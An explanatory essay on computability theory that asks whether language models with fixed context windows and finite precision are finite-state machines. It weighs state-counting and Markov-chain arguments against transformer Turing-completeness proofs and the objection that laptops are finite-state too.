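# Do Bounded Context and Finite Precision Make Language Models Finite-State in Practice?

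## Finite-state machines, Turing machines and the parts of a language model

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude run such a program repeatedly, adding one piece at a time, until they have an answer. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and it stores each of its numbers in a limited number of bits. On its own, it can therefore be in only finitely many internal states. Computer scientists call a device with finitely many states and no other memory a finite-state machine, and they have known since the 1950s that no such device can do some very simple tasks.

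Researchers disagree about what this implies for language models. Some hold that the finite-state description is correct and describes a real limit. Others reply that it applies equally well to every laptop and data centre, so it is not very informative. Still others argue that the power of the whole system depends on the files, tools and other storage that developers attach to a model.

### Three machines

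A finite-state machine reads a string of symbols once, from left to right. It has a fixed set of states, one of them the starting state, and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and symbol. Some states are accepting states, and the machine accepts the string if it is in one of them when the string ends. In this field, a "language" is a set of strings, and a regular language is one that some finite-state machine recognises, meaning that the machine accepts every string in the set and no others.

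A finite-state machine with two states, Even and Odd, can tell whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of 1s, a property called parity. The machine starts in Even, switches state at every 1, stays in the same state at every 0, and accepts if it finishes in Even. On the string 1011 it goes to Odd, stays in Odd, returns to Even and ends in Odd, so it rejects. The same two states are enough for a string of any length.

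No finite-state machine can check whether the two halves of a string such as 0110#0110 are equal for halves of every length. A machine with 1,000 states, for example, fails on some halves of ten bits. There are 1,024 different ten-bit strings, so at least two of them, *u* and *v*, must leave the machine in the same state. If the machine then reads #*u*, it must either accept both *u*#*u* and *v*#*u* or reject both, although it should accept only the first. A machine with more states fails in the same way on slightly longer halves. In the late 1950s, John Myhill and Anil Nerode developed this kind of argument into an exact test. Two strings belong to the same group if adding the same continuation to both always gives two strings that are in the language or two that are not. A language is regular if and only if the number of groups is finite, and that number is the fewest states a machine for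 the language can have.

The argument needs halves of unlimited length. If the halves are never longer than ten bits, a machine with a few thousand states can have every case built in. This is why theorists insist on unbounded inputs even though real inputs are always bounded. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues point out in their 2024 survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* that a maximum length makes every language finite and removes many of the distinctions between kinds of language.

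A Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in the 1930s, adds an unlimited tape to the finite set of states. The tape is divided into cells that hold one symbol each. At every step the machine reads the cell under its head, writes a symbol there, changes state and moves the head, all according to a finite table of rules. A linear-space machine is a Turing machine whose tape use may grow only in proportion to the length of its input. This is enough tape to compare two halves of an input. The machine crosses off the first symbol, moves to the matching place after the marker, checks the symbol there, crosses it off too, and returns for the next. Comparing halves of a thousand symbols takes about two million moves and no tape beyond the cells that the input already occupies.

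Each machine in the sequence finite-state, linear-space, Turing can recognise everything the one before it can, and more. String equality separates the finite-state machine from the linear-space machine. The halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop on a given input, separates the linear-space machine from the Turing machine. A Turing machine can recognise the cases that stop by running the program and accepting when it ends. A linear-space machine cannot recognise all and only these cases. On any given input, it has only finitely many combinations of state, head position and tape contents, so a run with more steps than that has begun to repeat itself and can safely be stopped. If a linear-space machine could recognise halting programs, adding a step counter would therefore produce a procedure that always gives a correct yes or no, and Turing proved that no such procedure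 exists.

A kind of machine is Turing-complete if, for every function that Turing machines can compute, some machine of that kind computes it. *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026), a paper on what deployed language models can compute, points out that each individual machine must therefore accept inputs of unlimited length.

### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which can be single characters, parts of words or whole words. Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a guide for developers, puts the average token at about four characters and 100 tokens at 60 to 80 English words. A model's vocabulary is the set of all tokens it can use.

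*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the steps such a model takes to get from a text to its next token. In the first step, embedding, the model replaces each token with a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. From the vector at each position the layer computes three others, called the query, the key and the value. To update position *i*, it multiplies the query at *i* with the key at each position *j*, entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by a constant. The result is a score *s*(*i*, *j*). It then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

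weight(*i*, *j*) = exp(*s*(*i*, *j*)) / Σₖ exp(*s*(*i*, *k*))

and takes the average of the value vectors with those weights. With three positions and scores of 2, 0 and 0, the weights are roughly 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the first position dominates. In a model that generates text, the sum covers only the current position and the ones before it. If all the scores are equal, the result is a plain average, and a layer whose values are 1 for the symbol "1" and 0 for the symbol "0" has then computed the share of 1s in everything so far.

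The other part of the layer, the feed-forward network, works at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, sets negative entries to zero in the simplest version, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each part adds its result to the vector it started from.

After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A decoding rule then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to these probabilities. One run through the layers, which yields one token, is called a single pass. The program appends the token to the text, and the longer text becomes the input for the next pass. Intermediate tokens that a model generates before its answer and takes as input in later passes are called a chain of thought.

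The recurrent network, an older design, reads one token at a time and carries forward a single vector, often called the hidden state, which it recomputes from the previous hidden state and the new token. This resembles a finite-state machine, which determines its next state from its current state and the next symbol. A vector with 4,096 entries still has 4,096 entries after ten million tokens, so whatever the network retains about the text has to fit in them. A transformer, by contrast, keeps keys and values for earlier tokens, so its working memory grows with the text. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives a figure of 890 bytes per token for the part of this memory that spans the whole text. That part stops growing at just under a gigabyte, because the model supports at most a million tokens.

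### What is fixed in a deployed model, and what can grow

A deployed model's vocabulary, its context window (the most tokens it can use to predict the next one), the number of bits used for each number, and its trained weights are all finite and stay fixed while it runs. Cui and colleagues therefore treat the model as one fixed function that maps a sequence of *N* tokens, where *N* is the size of the context window, to probabilities for the next token.

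In 2026 the usual context window is about a million tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists that figure for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, with at most 128,000 tokens of output. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model card from August, lists up to a million tokens of context and 64,000 of output. The developer page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input and 128,000 output. These two limits add up to the full window because input and output share it. By Google's rule of thumb, a million tokens is 600,000 to 800,000 English words, or several long novels. In 2024, Strobl and colleagues used the 128,000 tokens of GPT-4 Turbo as their example of a large window. Windows have grown from one model to the next, but each model's window has a fixed size.

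Some language models store numbers in as few as four bits, which can represent at most 16 values. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a main store of keys and values in a four-bit format. Every block of 16 numbers also shares an eight-bit scale factor, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per number. The model stores the keys and values for the most recent tokens in eight bits, because they proved sensitive to rounding. Weights can also have four bits each. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the preceding generation, describes this format for the weights of the model's "expert" sub-networks, only some of which are active for any token. Such models make up for low precision with a large number of weights. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion in its main network and another 196 billion in lookup tables. None of these formats changes with the length of the input.

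A system built around a model can store much more information than the model's window holds. A program can keep requesting tokens after the window is full if a context manager selects which earlier tokens to drop or shorten. The model can also write files and read them later, or call other programs. OpenAI lists file search, a command shell and a code interpreter among the tools that GPT-6 Astra can use. In its announcement of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic described tasks that ran to millions of tokens, more than one window holds, and reported that file-based memory helped the model play a long card game. For the newer Claude Fable 5.2, the company describes engineering work that lasts for days, with one copy of the model directing hundreds of others. The text, the files and the number of calls grow during such work, while the model's window and number formats stay the same.

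### Circuits of fixed depth

Theorists mostly compare a single pass of a transformer with Boolean circuits rather than with the three machines above. A circuit is a network of logic gates without loops. It takes a fixed number of input bits, so a circuit "family" has one circuit for each input length, and theorists usually require that some simple procedure generate them all. The depth of a circuit is the longest path from an input to the output, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain why circuits suit transformers. V4.1-Flash has 40 layers whether the prompt is ten tokens long or a million, so a longer prompt adds parallel work within each layer but no consecutive steps. Finite-state machines and recurrent networks take one more consecutive step for every symbol they read.

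AC0 and TC0 are classes of circuit families with constant depth, a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length, and no limit on the number of inputs to a gate. AC0 allows AND, OR and NOT gates, and TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Majority gates let a circuit count, which it must do to reproduce the averages in an attention layer. Whether AC0 or TC0 sets the limit on what a transformer can compute depends on assumptions about its numerical precision.

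Parity is not in AC0, because no family of circuits with constant depth and polynomial size can compute it from AND, OR and NOT gates alone. It is in TC0, which also allows majority gates. Adding constant inputs to a majority gate makes it test whether at least *k* of the input bits are 1. Exactly *k* bits are 1 when the test passes for *k* and fails for *k* + 1, and an OR of this condition over all even *k* is true when the number of 1s is even. The circuit has the same depth for every input length.

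The two measures therefore rank tasks differently. A finite-state machine can compute parity with only two states, but AC0 circuits cannot compute it at all. String equality is beyond every finite-state machine, yet it is easy for an AC0 circuit, which can compare all the matching pairs of symbols at once and join the results with a single AND. Some regular languages probably lie outside even TC0. Strobl and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a sequence of rearrangements returns five objects to their original order. A finite-state machine does this with 120 states, one for each possible order. Most theorists believe that no TC0 family can do it, though nobody has proved this, so a single pass of a transformer probably cannot do it either.

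### What a network could compute and what it learns

All of these classifications concern expressivity, meaning what a machine could compute under some choice of its weights. Training cannot teach a model a task that no weights can perform, and it may fail to find suitable weights even when they are proven to exist.

Parity has been the standard example of the gap between what transformers can recognise and what they learn. In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak designed by hand a transformer that recognises parity. But transformers trained on parity did not learn it in the experiments that Strobl and colleagues review. Bhattamishra and colleagues saw them fail in 2020 on strings of only 2 to 50 symbols, and Delétang and colleagues found in 2023 that they learned majority but not parity.

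## The view that a language model is a finite-state machine

Schuurmans (2023) states in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that a deterministic language model with a bounded input is equivalent to a finite-state machine. He was considering windows of about 4,096 tokens, and the result changes when he adds an external memory. For the model alone, people who hold this view assume only a finite vocabulary and a finite window, so their argument doesn't depend on facts about attention, layers or training.

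### Counting the states

A deployed model's weights do not change, so the tokens in its window determine the probabilities for the next token. If two runs reach the same window, the probabilities for all later text are the same in both, whatever text came before the window. The contents of the window therefore serve as the model's state, and the model has as many states as there are possible windows.

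With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each position in the window can hold any of 10^5 tokens. A window of one million positions then has

(10^5)^1,000,000 = 10^5,000,000

possible contents. Windows that are only partly full add about a thousandth of a percent to that number.

Each state takes little memory to store, even though the number of possible states is enormous. Picking one token out of 100,000 takes log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, so a full window of a million tokens takes about 16.6 million bits, or 2 megabytes. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made the same calculation for a smaller model in a 2023 notebook, which ArthurChiao (2023) translated into Chinese as *GPT 是如何工作的* ("How GPT works"). With 50,257 possible tokens and a window of 2,048, a state fits in about 4 kilobytes. Cleo Nardo (2023), in *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, calculated that GPT-3 has roughly 10^9628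 states.

This argument also needs fixed precision, because the keys and values that a program stores for earlier tokens can depend on tokens that have since left the window. If the program keeps those keys and values, the state has to include them as well as the tokens. They could take infinitely many values with unlimited precision, but only finitely many with a fixed number of bits. A gigabyte of storage, roughly what DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash needs for a full window, has 2^8,000,000,000 possible contents, which is far more than 10^5,000,000 but still finite.

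### A model with four states

Take a model with two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of two positions. It always produces its most probable token, and the program then drops the oldest token to make room. Suppose the model produces 1 when the two tokens in the window differ and 0 when they are the same:

| Window | Next token | New window |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 00 |
| 01 | 1 | 11 |
| 11 | 0 | 10 |
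| 10 | 1 | 01 |

Starting from 00, the model produces zeros forever. Starting from 01, it moves to 11, then 10, then back to 01, so the text repeats 011 forever.

Other rules give different loops, but every run must eventually loop unless it stops. Only four different windows exist, and a run of four steps passes through five windows, counting the one it started from, so at least one must occur twice. Because the model is deterministic, whatever followed that window the first time follows it again. If the model produced a stop token at 10, a run from 01 would end on its third step.

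The same reasoning applies to a window of a million tokens, except that the first repetition may take up to 10^5,000,000 steps. As with the linear-space machine, one could therefore determine whether any given run stops by counting its steps, so the model cannot be Turing-complete.

Some loops start much sooner. Nardo describes a window that holds 2,048 zeros. The most probable next token is another zero, and once the program adds it and drops the oldest one, the window is unchanged. The model's input is therefore the same after 5,000 zeros as after 2,048. A window full of "the dog and the dog and" cycles through three states. These short loops depend on the probabilities that the model learned, so counting does not predict them.

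### When the window is full

The toy model discards old tokens when its window is full. A program could handle a full window in other ways, and the choice affects what kind of finite machine results.

If the program stops when the context window is full, every run is at most one window long. The model can then accept only finitely many inputs, and in principle a lookup table could replace it. The model does not match even the two-state parity machine, which works on strings of any length.

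If the window slides, the model can produce text indefinitely, but it has no access to anything older than the window. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2023), in *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, points out that such a model is weaker than a finite-state machine in general. His example is the "even process", which produces 0s and 1s at random, except that 1s always come in runs of even length. A machine with two states can generate it, because it only has to track whether the current run is odd or even so far. A model with a sliding window cannot generate it exactly, because a window containing only 1s does not show where the run began, and so whether a 0 may come next. A longer window makes such cases rarer but does not eliminate them.

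A program can also feed a long input to the model piece by piece. After each piece, the model writes a short summary of the input so far, and the program puts that summary in front of the next piece. For parity, a one-token summary, "even" or "odd", is enough. This comes closest to the textbook finite-state machine, with the summary as its state. Cui and colleagues prove that, with a fixed window and fixed precision, this arrangement recognises only regular languages. The proof does not cover programs that store text elsewhere for the model to use later.

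### Sampling and Markov chains

Most deployed models choose the next token at random, so a window has many possible successors. A system that moves among finitely many states, with probabilities that depend only on its current state, is a finite Markov chain. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) constructs this chain for any model with a vocabulary of *T* tokens and a sliding window of *K* tokens. The states are all the strings of 1 to *K* tokens, so *T* = 2 and *K* = 3 give 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. A shorter string grows by one token at each step until it fills the window. The window then stays full, so from that point the chain visits only strings of *K* tokens.

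Statisticians also call such a model a Markov chain of order *K*. *Transformers as Markov processes*, a post on a site of the Stuttgart computing centre HLRS, explains that the order depends on what counts as a state. It is *K* if a state is a single token, because the next token depends on the last *K*, and 1 if a state is the whole window, because the next window depends only on the current one. The post concludes that the finite number of states matters more for the limits of these models than the order does.

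Karpathy's notebook contains a complete chain small enough to draw. His model had a window of three binary tokens, eight states (he left out the shorter strings) and 12,656 weights. He trained it for 50 steps on the sequence 111101111011110, in which 101 is always followed by 1, and the model gave that 1 a probability of 79%. After 111, 0 and 1 are about equally common in the sequence, and the model gave them probabilities of 55% and 45%. After 000, the model gave 1 a probability of about three quarters. That window never occurs in the sequence, so the preference came from the network's design.

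In a large model, nearly every window is like 000 in that it never appears in the training data. Zekri and colleagues compare the 5 × 10^11 tokens in GPT-3's training data with the roughly 10^9632 transitions in its chain. Describing the model as a Markov chain is correct, but it does not explain how the model produces sensible probabilities for windows that nobody has written. Shalizi similarly notes that Markov models of text are old and that, as far as he knows, no earlier one came close to what current language models do.

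The Markov description does yield a result about very long runs. The formula that turns scores into probabilities gives every token at least a small chance, so any full window can turn into any other within *K* steps. It follows, as Zekri and colleagues prove, that the chain has exactly one stationary distribution, a set of long-run frequencies that do not depend on the prompt. After *n* steps, for *n* of at least *K*, each probability differs from its long-run value by at most

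(1 − 2ε)^(⌊*n*/*K*⌋ − 1)

where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in *K* steps. They tested this on a toy model with a window of three binary tokens. Its speed depended heavily on temperature, a setting that evens out the probabilities when raised and sharpens them when lowered. At a temperature of 1 the chain converged in 300 steps, and at 2 in 30. At 0.2 it had not converged after a million.

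The bound is of no practical use for a commercial model, because it guarantees nothing until the model has produced more than 10^5,000,000 tokens. Starting from any window, the probabilities of reaching the 10^5,000,000 full windows add up to one, so ε, the smallest such probability, is at most 10^−5,000,000. Zekri and colleagues set ε to one in a million in one illustration, but no model with an ordinary vocabulary and window could have an ε that large. Real convergence may be faster than the bound, but nobody has shown that it is fast enough to observe.

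The proof also assumes that every token has nonzero probability and that the run never ends. Many decoding rules discard improbable tokens. The chain may then have several separate loops, and the prompt determines which one it enters. If a token that ends the run always has nonzero probability, the model will eventually stop with probability one.

### Fixed models as transducers

In *Large Language Models and the Extended Church-Turing Thesis*, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2024) state the finite-state view as a set of theorems about trained, deterministic language models with finite precision and no added memory. They compare these models with finite-state transducers, which are finite-state machines that also write output. Their transducers can move back and forth over the input but cannot write on it.

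Their first theorem is that for any such model, there is a transducer that can simulate it. A Turing machine can simulate the model, since the model is a program. Because the model has a bounded size, the Turing machine needs only a constant amount of tape, which makes it no more powerful than a finite-state machine. They conclude that "No LLM is Turing complete". They concede that the transducer would have an astronomical number of states and would give less insight into the model's answers than the model itself does.

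Conversely, for any transducer and any length *n*, they describe a model that imitates the transducer on inputs of up to *n* symbols. The model has one token for each of the transducer's rules, such as "in state Odd, on a 1, move right and change to Even". Attention selects the rule that applies, the model produces that rule's token, and the process repeats.

From the two results they infer that fixed models and transducers are equally powerful, within the input limits of the models. That qualification matters a great deal, because one transducer works on inputs of every length, while their construction needs a new model each time the input outgrows the window. The proofs are also only outlines, in a paper they call "pre-formal". None of this weakens the upper bound, which is the part the finite-state view relies on.

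They also explain how a finite-state machine could handle natural language, which linguists generally consider more complex than any regular language. Any finite stretch of a language also belongs to some regular language, they argue, so the difference appears only in sufficiently long texts. This argument is sound, and it explains why the impressive performance of language models does not refute the finite-state view.

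The finite-state view is less convincing as an explanation of why models of the time were poor at simple arithmetic. A finite-state machine can add numbers of any length if it receives the digits in pairs, starting from the right, because it only has to carry a 0 or a 1 to the next pair. Schuurmans also notes that addition is a finite-state operation. Mistakes in short sums must have had some other cause, such as training or the way the digits were presented.

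### Proofs that transformers are Turing-complete

Many papers since 2019 seem to contradict the finite-state view. For example, *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) treats it as known that transformers with a constant bit-size are Turing-complete. If the finite-state view is right, the unlimited memory in these proofs must come from outside a fixed model.

Hessameddin Akhlaghpour's essay *Are Transformers Turing-Complete?* (2023, revised 2024) reviews sixteen papers. He judges that five wrongly claim Turing-completeness for their models, eight describe universal machines that resemble transformers but work in critically different ways, and three more don't make the claim but give readers the impression that they do. Some papers belong to more than one group. The informal proof in the 2018 paper *Universal Transformers*, for instance, sets the number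 of recurrent steps equal to the length of the input.

Akhlaghpour objects to proofs that require infinitely many bits of precision, but not to those that need a large finite number. If a computation needs more bits, he argues, one can run it with more bits, just as one can move a program to a computer with more memory.

He also no longer holds the finite-state view. His first version stated that a finite-state machine can simulate any transformer, but two readers convinced him that this was wrong, because attention can apply the same weights to any number of tokens. A transformer may perform badly on texts longer than those it was trained on, but its architecture sets no maximum length. He now says that nobody had shown transformers to be Turing-complete as of October 2024, and that the finite-state argument does not rule out that they are.

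Cui and colleagues answer this point in a footnote to their conference poster. They agree that a longer window usually leaves the number of weights unchanged, except in designs that learn a separate vector for each position. But a model that works with a short window may not work reliably with a longer one, so they treat the window as a property of the model. The disagreement is mostly about what the word "transformer" refers to. Akhlaghpour's correction is right for the architecture, while the counting argument is right for a product such as GPT-6 Astra, whose window has a fixed limit.

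Cui and colleagues distinguish fixed systems from scaling families. A fixed system has one model (with its weights, window and precision), one decoding rule and one context manager, and it must handle inputs of every length. A scaling family may use a different model whenever the input or the computation gets longer. Cui and colleagues compare such families to circuits. In 1972 John Savage showed that if a Turing machine solves a problem in *T*(*n*) steps, then for each input length *n* there is a circuit of size proportional to at most *T*(*n*)² that solves it. Each circuit handles only one input length, so no single circuit is a universal computer.

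They then sort fourteen works by the assumptions each one makes: Dehghani et al. and Pérez et al. (2019); Bhattamishra et al. (2020); Giannou et al. (2023); Merrill and Sabharwal, Li et al., Malach, Roberts, Back De Luca and Fountoulakis, and Nowak et al. (2024); Qiu et al., Hou et al., and Li and Wang (2025); and Jiang et al. (2026). In the table, *n* is the length of the input, *t* is the number of tokens the model has generated, and *s*(*n*) is the amount of tape the simulated Turing machine needs.

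| What grows | Window | Bits of precision | Works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | *n* + *t* | unbounded | Dehghani and colleagues; Pérez and colleagues; Bhattamishra and colleagues; Roberts; Nowak and colleagues; Jiang and colleagues |
| Both | *n* + *t* | polynomial in *n* | Li and colleagues |
| Both | *n* + *t* | logarithmic in *n* + *t* | Merrill and Sabharwal; Li and colleagues; Qiu and colleagues; Hou and colleagues |
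| Both | *n* | unbounded | Back De Luca and Fountoulakis |
| Both | *n* | logarithmic in *n* | Giannou and colleagues |
| Window only | *n* + *t* | constant | Malach |
| Window only | *s*(*n*) | constant | Li and Wang |

Li and colleagues appear twice because they give results for two levels of precision. They and Malach claim only to simulate Turing machines on given inputs, not to prove Turing-completeness. The precision given for Dehghani and colleagues, Hou and colleagues, and Malach is Cui and colleagues' interpretation, since the original papers set no explicit bound.

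The window grows in all fourteen works, and precision also grows in twelve of them. Settling the argument about precision would therefore not be enough to make these proofs apply to deployed models. For example, Li and Wang's *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* keeps the number of bits per token constant, but it needs a window as long as the tape that the Turing machine uses.

Cui and colleagues accept these proofs as results about resources, which show how large a window or how much precision a computation of a given size needs. They also cite two works, one by Schuurmans and one by Schuurmans and colleagues, that achieve Turing-completeness with a fixed window and fixed precision by changing the system around the model.

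### How much the bound excludes

The counting argument proves that no model with a fixed window and fixed precision is Turing-complete by itself, whatever its architecture or training. It also shows the input size at which particular tasks become impossible. For example, a machine that reads a string once needs at least 2^*n* states to check whether the string's two *n*-bit halves are equal. A machine with 10^5,000,000 states must therefore fail on some strings once the halves exceed about 16.6 million bits, when each half is as large as everything the window can hold.

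The number of states does not rule out any smaller task. A model that had produced a billion tokens every second since the Big Bang would have produced fewer than 10^27, and would not yet have had to repeat a state. The 2-megabyte figure is more informative, because that is plenty of room for the working notes of most tasks that people give a language model, but too little for an exact comparison of two 10-megabyte files in a single reading.

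An upper bound on states also does not show how many of them a model can use. A model may fail to compare halves of fifty bits, even though the count would allow millions, because of its depth, precision or training. The count changes once new text comes in from outside. Karpathy remarks in his notebook that the finite-state analysis quickly breaks down when a search tool or another source feeds text to the model. Nardo, who counts GPT-3's states, calls the running system "practically Turing-complete" in the same essay.

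## The view that finite-state is the wrong description

A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory stores 128 billion bits, so it has at least 2^128,000,000,000 possible states. That is far more than a language model with a million-token window has, but it is still finite, so the laptop is a finite-state machine in the same sense as the model. When a spreadsheet shows the wrong total, engineers find out why by reading the program and inspecting what is in memory, not by listing the laptop's states. A table with one row for every state would be too large to write down, and a reader couldn't tell from it that the laptop was adding up a column.

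*Where is GPT in the Chomsky Hierarchy?* (2025), a blog post, accepts that a finite window makes a model finite-state but calls this "not really in the spirit of the question", because the molecules in a brain can also take up only finitely many arrangements. People who react this way accept the arithmetic but object to drawing conclusions about language models from a property that laptops and brains share.

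### Memory that the rules do not limit

Hessameddin Akhlaghpour, the neuroscientist who wrote the critique of Turing-completeness proofs, has also given the most careful version of this objection. He made the argument in an appendix to *An RNA-Based Theory of Natural Universal Computation* (2020), where he proposed that cells compute by editing RNA. He returned to it in *Can a finite physical device be Turing equivalent?*, an essay on his blog, Life Is Computation. Noosphere89 (2025) quoted the essay's main passages in a post of the same title on the forum LessWrong.

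Akhlaghpour argues that a Turing machine needs memory that can grow, not infinite memory. At any moment it has used only finitely many cells of its tape. It would compute exactly the same things if it started with a short tape and gained another cell whenever the head reached the end. A finite-state machine's memory cannot grow, because its table of rules lists every state it will ever have. A Turing machine's rules don't specify the length of the tape, so only physics and money limit how long the tape can get.

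Checking whether parentheses balance shows how a program differs from a finite-state machine. A short program can do it with a counter that goes up at every "(" and down at every ")", rejecting the string if the counter ever drops below zero or doesn't end at zero. A finite-state machine for parentheses nested up to 1,000 deep needs 1,002 states, one for each depth from 0 to 1,000 and one for rejection. A depth of 1,001 requires a new machine, while the program stays the same and needs only 30 bits of memory for a depth of a billion.

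Akhlaghpour adds that finite-state machines are idealisations too. The textbook definition sets no limit on input length, running time or energy supply, and any real parity checker will eventually break down. With those physical limits in the definition, a finite-state machine would be no more powerful than a lookup table. Frank van der Velde, in a 1993 paper on the brain, treated finite-state machines as realistic and Turing machines as fanciful. Akhlaghpour's argument is a good reply to that view, but it doesn't show that any particular laptop is Turing-complete.

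### Objections from LessWrong

The commenter jbash replied to Noosphere89 that every computer anyone can build has a specific amount of memory, while a program on a Turing-complete machine must never run out of it. Another commenter, β-redex, added that the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Any real computer must therefore eventually halt or repeat itself, just like a model with a limited window.

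Noosphere89 answered that the question is whether the same code would still work if the computer had more memory and time. Noosphere89 conceded that if the universe does set a maximum, one could in principle redesign any computer as a finite-state machine. But the software would then be part of the hardware, and people would have to throw both away whenever they needed to handle a larger input.

Noosphere89 came to see the disagreement with jbash as mostly about definitions, which seems right. jbash has the better case on the definition, since a laptop whose memory nobody may expand is not Turing-complete. But β-redex asked a more useful question, which was why Turing machines are such good models of real computers when nobody can build one. β-redex answered that most real problems fit into the available memory, and programmers can usually predict which ones won't. Another reason, from Akhlaghpour's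 argument, is that a program written for a small memory also works in a large one.

This suggests testing whether someone can add memory without changing the machine. One of jbash's examples shows that this test is harder to pass than the essay implies. The 6502, a processor from the 1970s, uses 16-bit addresses, so its programs cannot directly address more than 65,536 bytes. That limit comes from the processor's design, not from physics. A processor with 64-bit addresses has the same kind of limit, at about 18 million terabytes.

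A programming language can avoid the memory limit that fixed-width addresses impose. *Re: infinite state machines*, a 1999 post on a compilers newsgroup, points out that Java's definition leaves the width of a memory reference open, so only particular implementations have a limit. A tape also avoids the limit, because the machine moves only one cell left or right at a time and needs no addresses.

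### More RAM and a longer window

Upgrading a laptop from 16 to 64 gigabytes of memory leaves its processor and programs unchanged. A sorting program that used to run out of memory on a large file can now finish, and it sorts correctly because each instruction depends only on the few memory locations it names, however much memory the laptop has.

A transformer passes part of this test. Its weights can process any number of tokens, as Akhlaghpour acknowledged when he corrected his critique. Enlarging the window also doesn't change the output for a text that already fitted, because attention covers only the tokens present. Poggio and Buchet (2026), in *Are Transformers Just "Stochastic Parrots"?*, go further and describe the transformer as a programmable computer. In their account, attention fetches stored items by similarity instead of by address, the feed-forward network does the processing,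 and training writes the program. They conclude that such architectures can solve any problem an ordinary computer can, "given enough time and memory". A model with a fixed window does not meet that condition, so their conclusion can only apply to the architecture.

The analogy with RAM weakens once the text is longer than any of the training texts. Some models learn a separate vector for every position, and a model that learned 2,048 of them has none for position 2,049. Others compute positions from a formula that works at any distance, but training never adjusted their weights for the longer distances. So even if a longer window can hold the text, the model may not be able to use it properly.

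Attention also spreads over more tokens. Suppose that one earlier token matters and gets a score of 10, while all the others get 0. In a text of *n* tokens, the weight on the one that matters is

*e*^10 / (*e*^10 + *n* − 1)

which is about 96% for a thousand tokens and 2% for a million. To keep the weight at 96%, the score would have to rise to about 17. Most transformers normalise their vectors, so a model with fixed weights has a highest score that it can reach, and beyond some length no single token can stand out by its score alone. Extra RAM has no comparable effect on a processor, which reads the location it asks for and ignores the rest.

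*Where is GPT in the Chomsky Hierarchy?* describes a limit that applies even with an infinite window. The vectors and scores in a transformer stay within fixed bounds, so the probability of the token that ends the text never falls below some fixed value. If that value is one in a million, a run lasts at most a million tokens on average. The argument applies only to programs that sample from all tokens, not to those that always take the most probable one.

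Akhlaghpour doesn't think that the neural networks now in use are universal computers. He considers room for more memory necessary for universal computation, but not sufficient. He told Middlebrooks (2024), in *Hessameddin Akhlaghpour outlines how RNA may implement universal computation*, that current machine learning searches a space smaller than that of all computable functions. He is also unimpressed by proofs from the 1990s that store a whole tape in the digits of one number. The digits of 0.31416, for example, can serve as a stack of symbols. Multiplying by ten moves the top digit, 3, in front of the decimal point, where the network can read it and remove it. More digits provide more memory, but Akhlaghpour estimates that a physical quantity can realistically store less than a few dozen bits. Even a tiny error in the equations of these designs also produces a completely different system.

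### How small a description can be

The complaint that a table of states would be uselessly large can be stated mathematically. Theorists call one kind of description more succinct than another if it can define the same languages in much less space. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that transformers can be far more succinct than finite-state machines.

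They study a simplified transformer with "unique hard attention". Each position takes information only from the position with the highest score, so attention cannot spread out as it does in the calculation above. If several positions tie, a fixed rule picks the leftmost or rightmost one. The model has no position vectors, but it can restrict attention to earlier or later positions. Every number has a fixed number of bits, whatever the length of the input.

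One of their examples uses blocks that each contain a four-bit number, a letter and a marker:

0000a#0001b#0010c#…#1111b#

The numbers must go up by one from block to block, and only certain letters may follow one another. The transformer checks the numbers by having each marker attend to the nearest earlier marker and comparing the numbers before the two markers. The last 0 in the earlier number must become 1, any 1s after it must become 0, and the other bits must stay the same, as when 0101 becomes 0110.

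The shortest string that passes has 16 blocks of six symbols, or 96 symbols. A finite-state machine for the task needs at least 97 states. With fewer, it would be in the same state twice while reading the string, so it would also wrongly accept the shorter string made by cutting out the symbols between those two points. With 20-bit numbers, the shortest string has about 23 million symbols, so the machine needs more than 23 million states, while the transformer only has to compare 20 pairs of bits instead of four.

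Bergsträßer and colleagues then arrange such blocks in rows. The transformer can check each block against the one before it and against the most recent block with the same number, which is directly above it. Successive rows can therefore record the steps of a Turing machine with 2^*n* cells of tape. Bergsträßer and colleagues choose one that counts in binary until every cell contains a 1, which takes at least 2^(2^*n*) steps. The transformer's size grows only as a power of *n*, while an equivalent finite-state machine needs more than 2^(2^*n*) states. For *n* = 10, that is more than 10^308.

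A recurrent network with *b* bits in its hidden state has at most 2^*b* states, so it needs at least 2^*n* bits. That comes to 1,024 bits for *n* = 10 and more than a billion for *n* = 30.

These proofs require a finite-state machine to agree with the transformer on strings of every length. For *n* = 10, the shortest string that the transformer accepts has more than 10^308 symbols. A finite-state machine with a single state that rejects everything would therefore agree with the transformer on every string that anyone could give it.

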